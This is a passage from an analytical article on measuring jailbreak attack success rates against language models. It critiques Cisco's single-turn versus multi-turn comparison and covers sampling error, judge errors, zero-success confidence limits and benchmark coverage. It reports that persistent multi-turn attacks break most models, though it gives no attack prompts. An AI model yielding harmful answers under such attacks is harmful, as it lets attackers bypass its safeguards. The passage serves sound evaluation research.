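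Comparisons within either column are fairly coherent because every model faced the same tests. Comparing the two columns is harder. One column uses 2,006 prompts and the other fewer than 500 attacks, so the requests don't match one for one, and the tests differ in more than the number of turns. GPT-5.4's ninefold rise might come partly from harder requests or more chances to succeed.

Nova Micro's ASR fell from 64.9% in single-turn attacks to 30.9% in multi-turn attacks, almost certainly because the requests differed or the multi-turn attacks left out prompts that would have worked. An attacker in a conversation can open with the single-turn prompt and stop if it works, so on the same requests and with the same judge, the best multi-turn attack can't do worse than the single prompt. Conley and Chang suggest that some models may be disproportionately resilient over several turns, but an attacker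 would use whichever approach worked better. By that standard, Nova 2 Lite's ASR is closer to 34% than to 8%, and it is no longer the safest model in the comparison.

Other work supports the finding that conversations expose more weaknesses than single messages. *MultiBreak* (2026) used the same harmful goals for single-turn and multi-turn attacks and found that a single attempt was more likely to succeed when it had more turns. *MT-JailBench* (2026) cautions that one multi-turn method may beat another simply because it searches for longer. A fair test would give single-turn attackers as many messages as multi-turn attackers, with each single-turn message starting a new conversation.

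Sampling error also makes the ranking less reliable. For GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate, the usual formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 3.9 percentage points. That formula assumes independent attacks, but Cisco's data contain about 4.8 attacks per conversation. If attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the margin is wider. A correlation of 0.5 between their outcomes would widen it to about 6.7 points. Six of the 15 models have multi-turn rates between 11.2% and 13.5%, so their order means little. Results for individual topics are even less precise, because most are based on only five attacks per model.

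Cisco's security team chose the prompts partly because they had high success rates, and Conley and Chang warn that the results don't estimate how often harm occurs in real use. This selection can also favour some models over others, because prompts developed against one model may work better on its close relatives, as transfer attacks do. Conley and Chang also didn't re-check the labels, and they report no judge error rates for individual models. This matters a great deal for the lowest scores, since a false positive rate of 2% would produce nearly all of Claude Opus 4.5's 2.19% attack success rate.

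The two Grok rows come from the same model under the same tests, without and with a reasoning mode, which lets the model work through a problem before it answers. Switching this mode on cut the multi-turn ASR by 44.8 points, more than the gap between most pairs of models in the table. An ASR therefore describes a model with particular settings, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues include the settings in the estimand. Cisco's ASRs also don't describe finished products, which usually add filters and instructions that Cisco left out.

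Cisco sells security products, and its blog post on the report says that the findings are meant to inform tools like its own AI Defense. A finding that no model is safe by itself helps sell such tools. Chang told Help Net Security, in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, that protective layers around a model reduce the risk without eliminating it. Cisco's commercial interest is a reason to want an independent group to repeat the measurements with matched requests and publish the judge's errors, although it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

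Newer models have since appeared, so the table is no longer a guide to the strongest systems. Cisco's guidance on defending against AI attacks mentions its work with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, neither of which is among the 15 models.

### What zero successes can establish

As models improve, more tests will end with no successful attacks. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 100 and p = 3%, this is about 5%. After zero successes in 100 attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is therefore about 3%. For larger tests, the limit is close to 3/n, an approximation medical statisticians call the rule of three.

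By definition, a model at exactly that limit would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in the next 100 attempts. If every request were equally likely to succeed, an attacker who tried each one 100 times would break 95% of them. A model can therefore show no failures when each request is tried once, yet fail on nearly all of them against a persistent attacker. The limit also assumes that the judge catches every harmful answer. If it catches only half, the true rate could be about 6%.

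Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, builds on this arithmetic to argue against some people's conclusion that red-team benchmarks are close to worthless. Kaur accepts the criticisms by Chouldechova and colleagues, who don't draw that conclusion themselves. They object to unsound comparisons, and they agree that red teaming can find real weaknesses without producing a rate. Kaur argues that the value of a clean result depends on how rare the harm is.

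If an attack fails on all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a common set of harmful prompts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true success rate is 0.57%. At a true rate of 1%, this result would occur only 0.5% of the time, so it is good evidence that the rate is lower. At a true rate of 0.1%, it would occur 59% of the time, so it is little evidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Lowering the chance of seeing no successes to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts at a true rate of 0.1% and about 30,000 at 0.01%.

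It takes more prompts to show that one model is safer than another than to show that a single model is fairly safe. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between attack success rates of 1% and 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model. A test using AdvBench would detect that difference only 23% of the time, and even Cisco's 2,006 single-turn prompts per model would be too few.

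All these numbers assume independent trials, and prompts often come in families of close variants. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts are worth about 274 independent ones. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial of that procedure and not 100.

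Kaur gives an example of how easily readers can overlook what a success rate counts. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 had given an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in all. The published rate of about 1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, is the share of prompts with at least one such answer. A typical user would experience the share of answers, which the published figures don't give.

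Kaur also argues that a high ASR doesn't make an attack a good test. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time on unsafe models and 10% of the time on acceptable ones. A single failure then lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the attack instead succeeds 85% of the time on acceptable models, a failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Best-of-many attacks can fail to separate safer models from the rest because, with enough attempts, they succeed against almost every model. To measure how well an attack separates them, a tester has to run it on models already known to be acceptable or unsafe, and Kaur admits that these success rates are hard to estimate, especially for acceptable models.

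Even a large test covers only the kinds of requests it contains. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so this doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, and considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the existing benchmarks.
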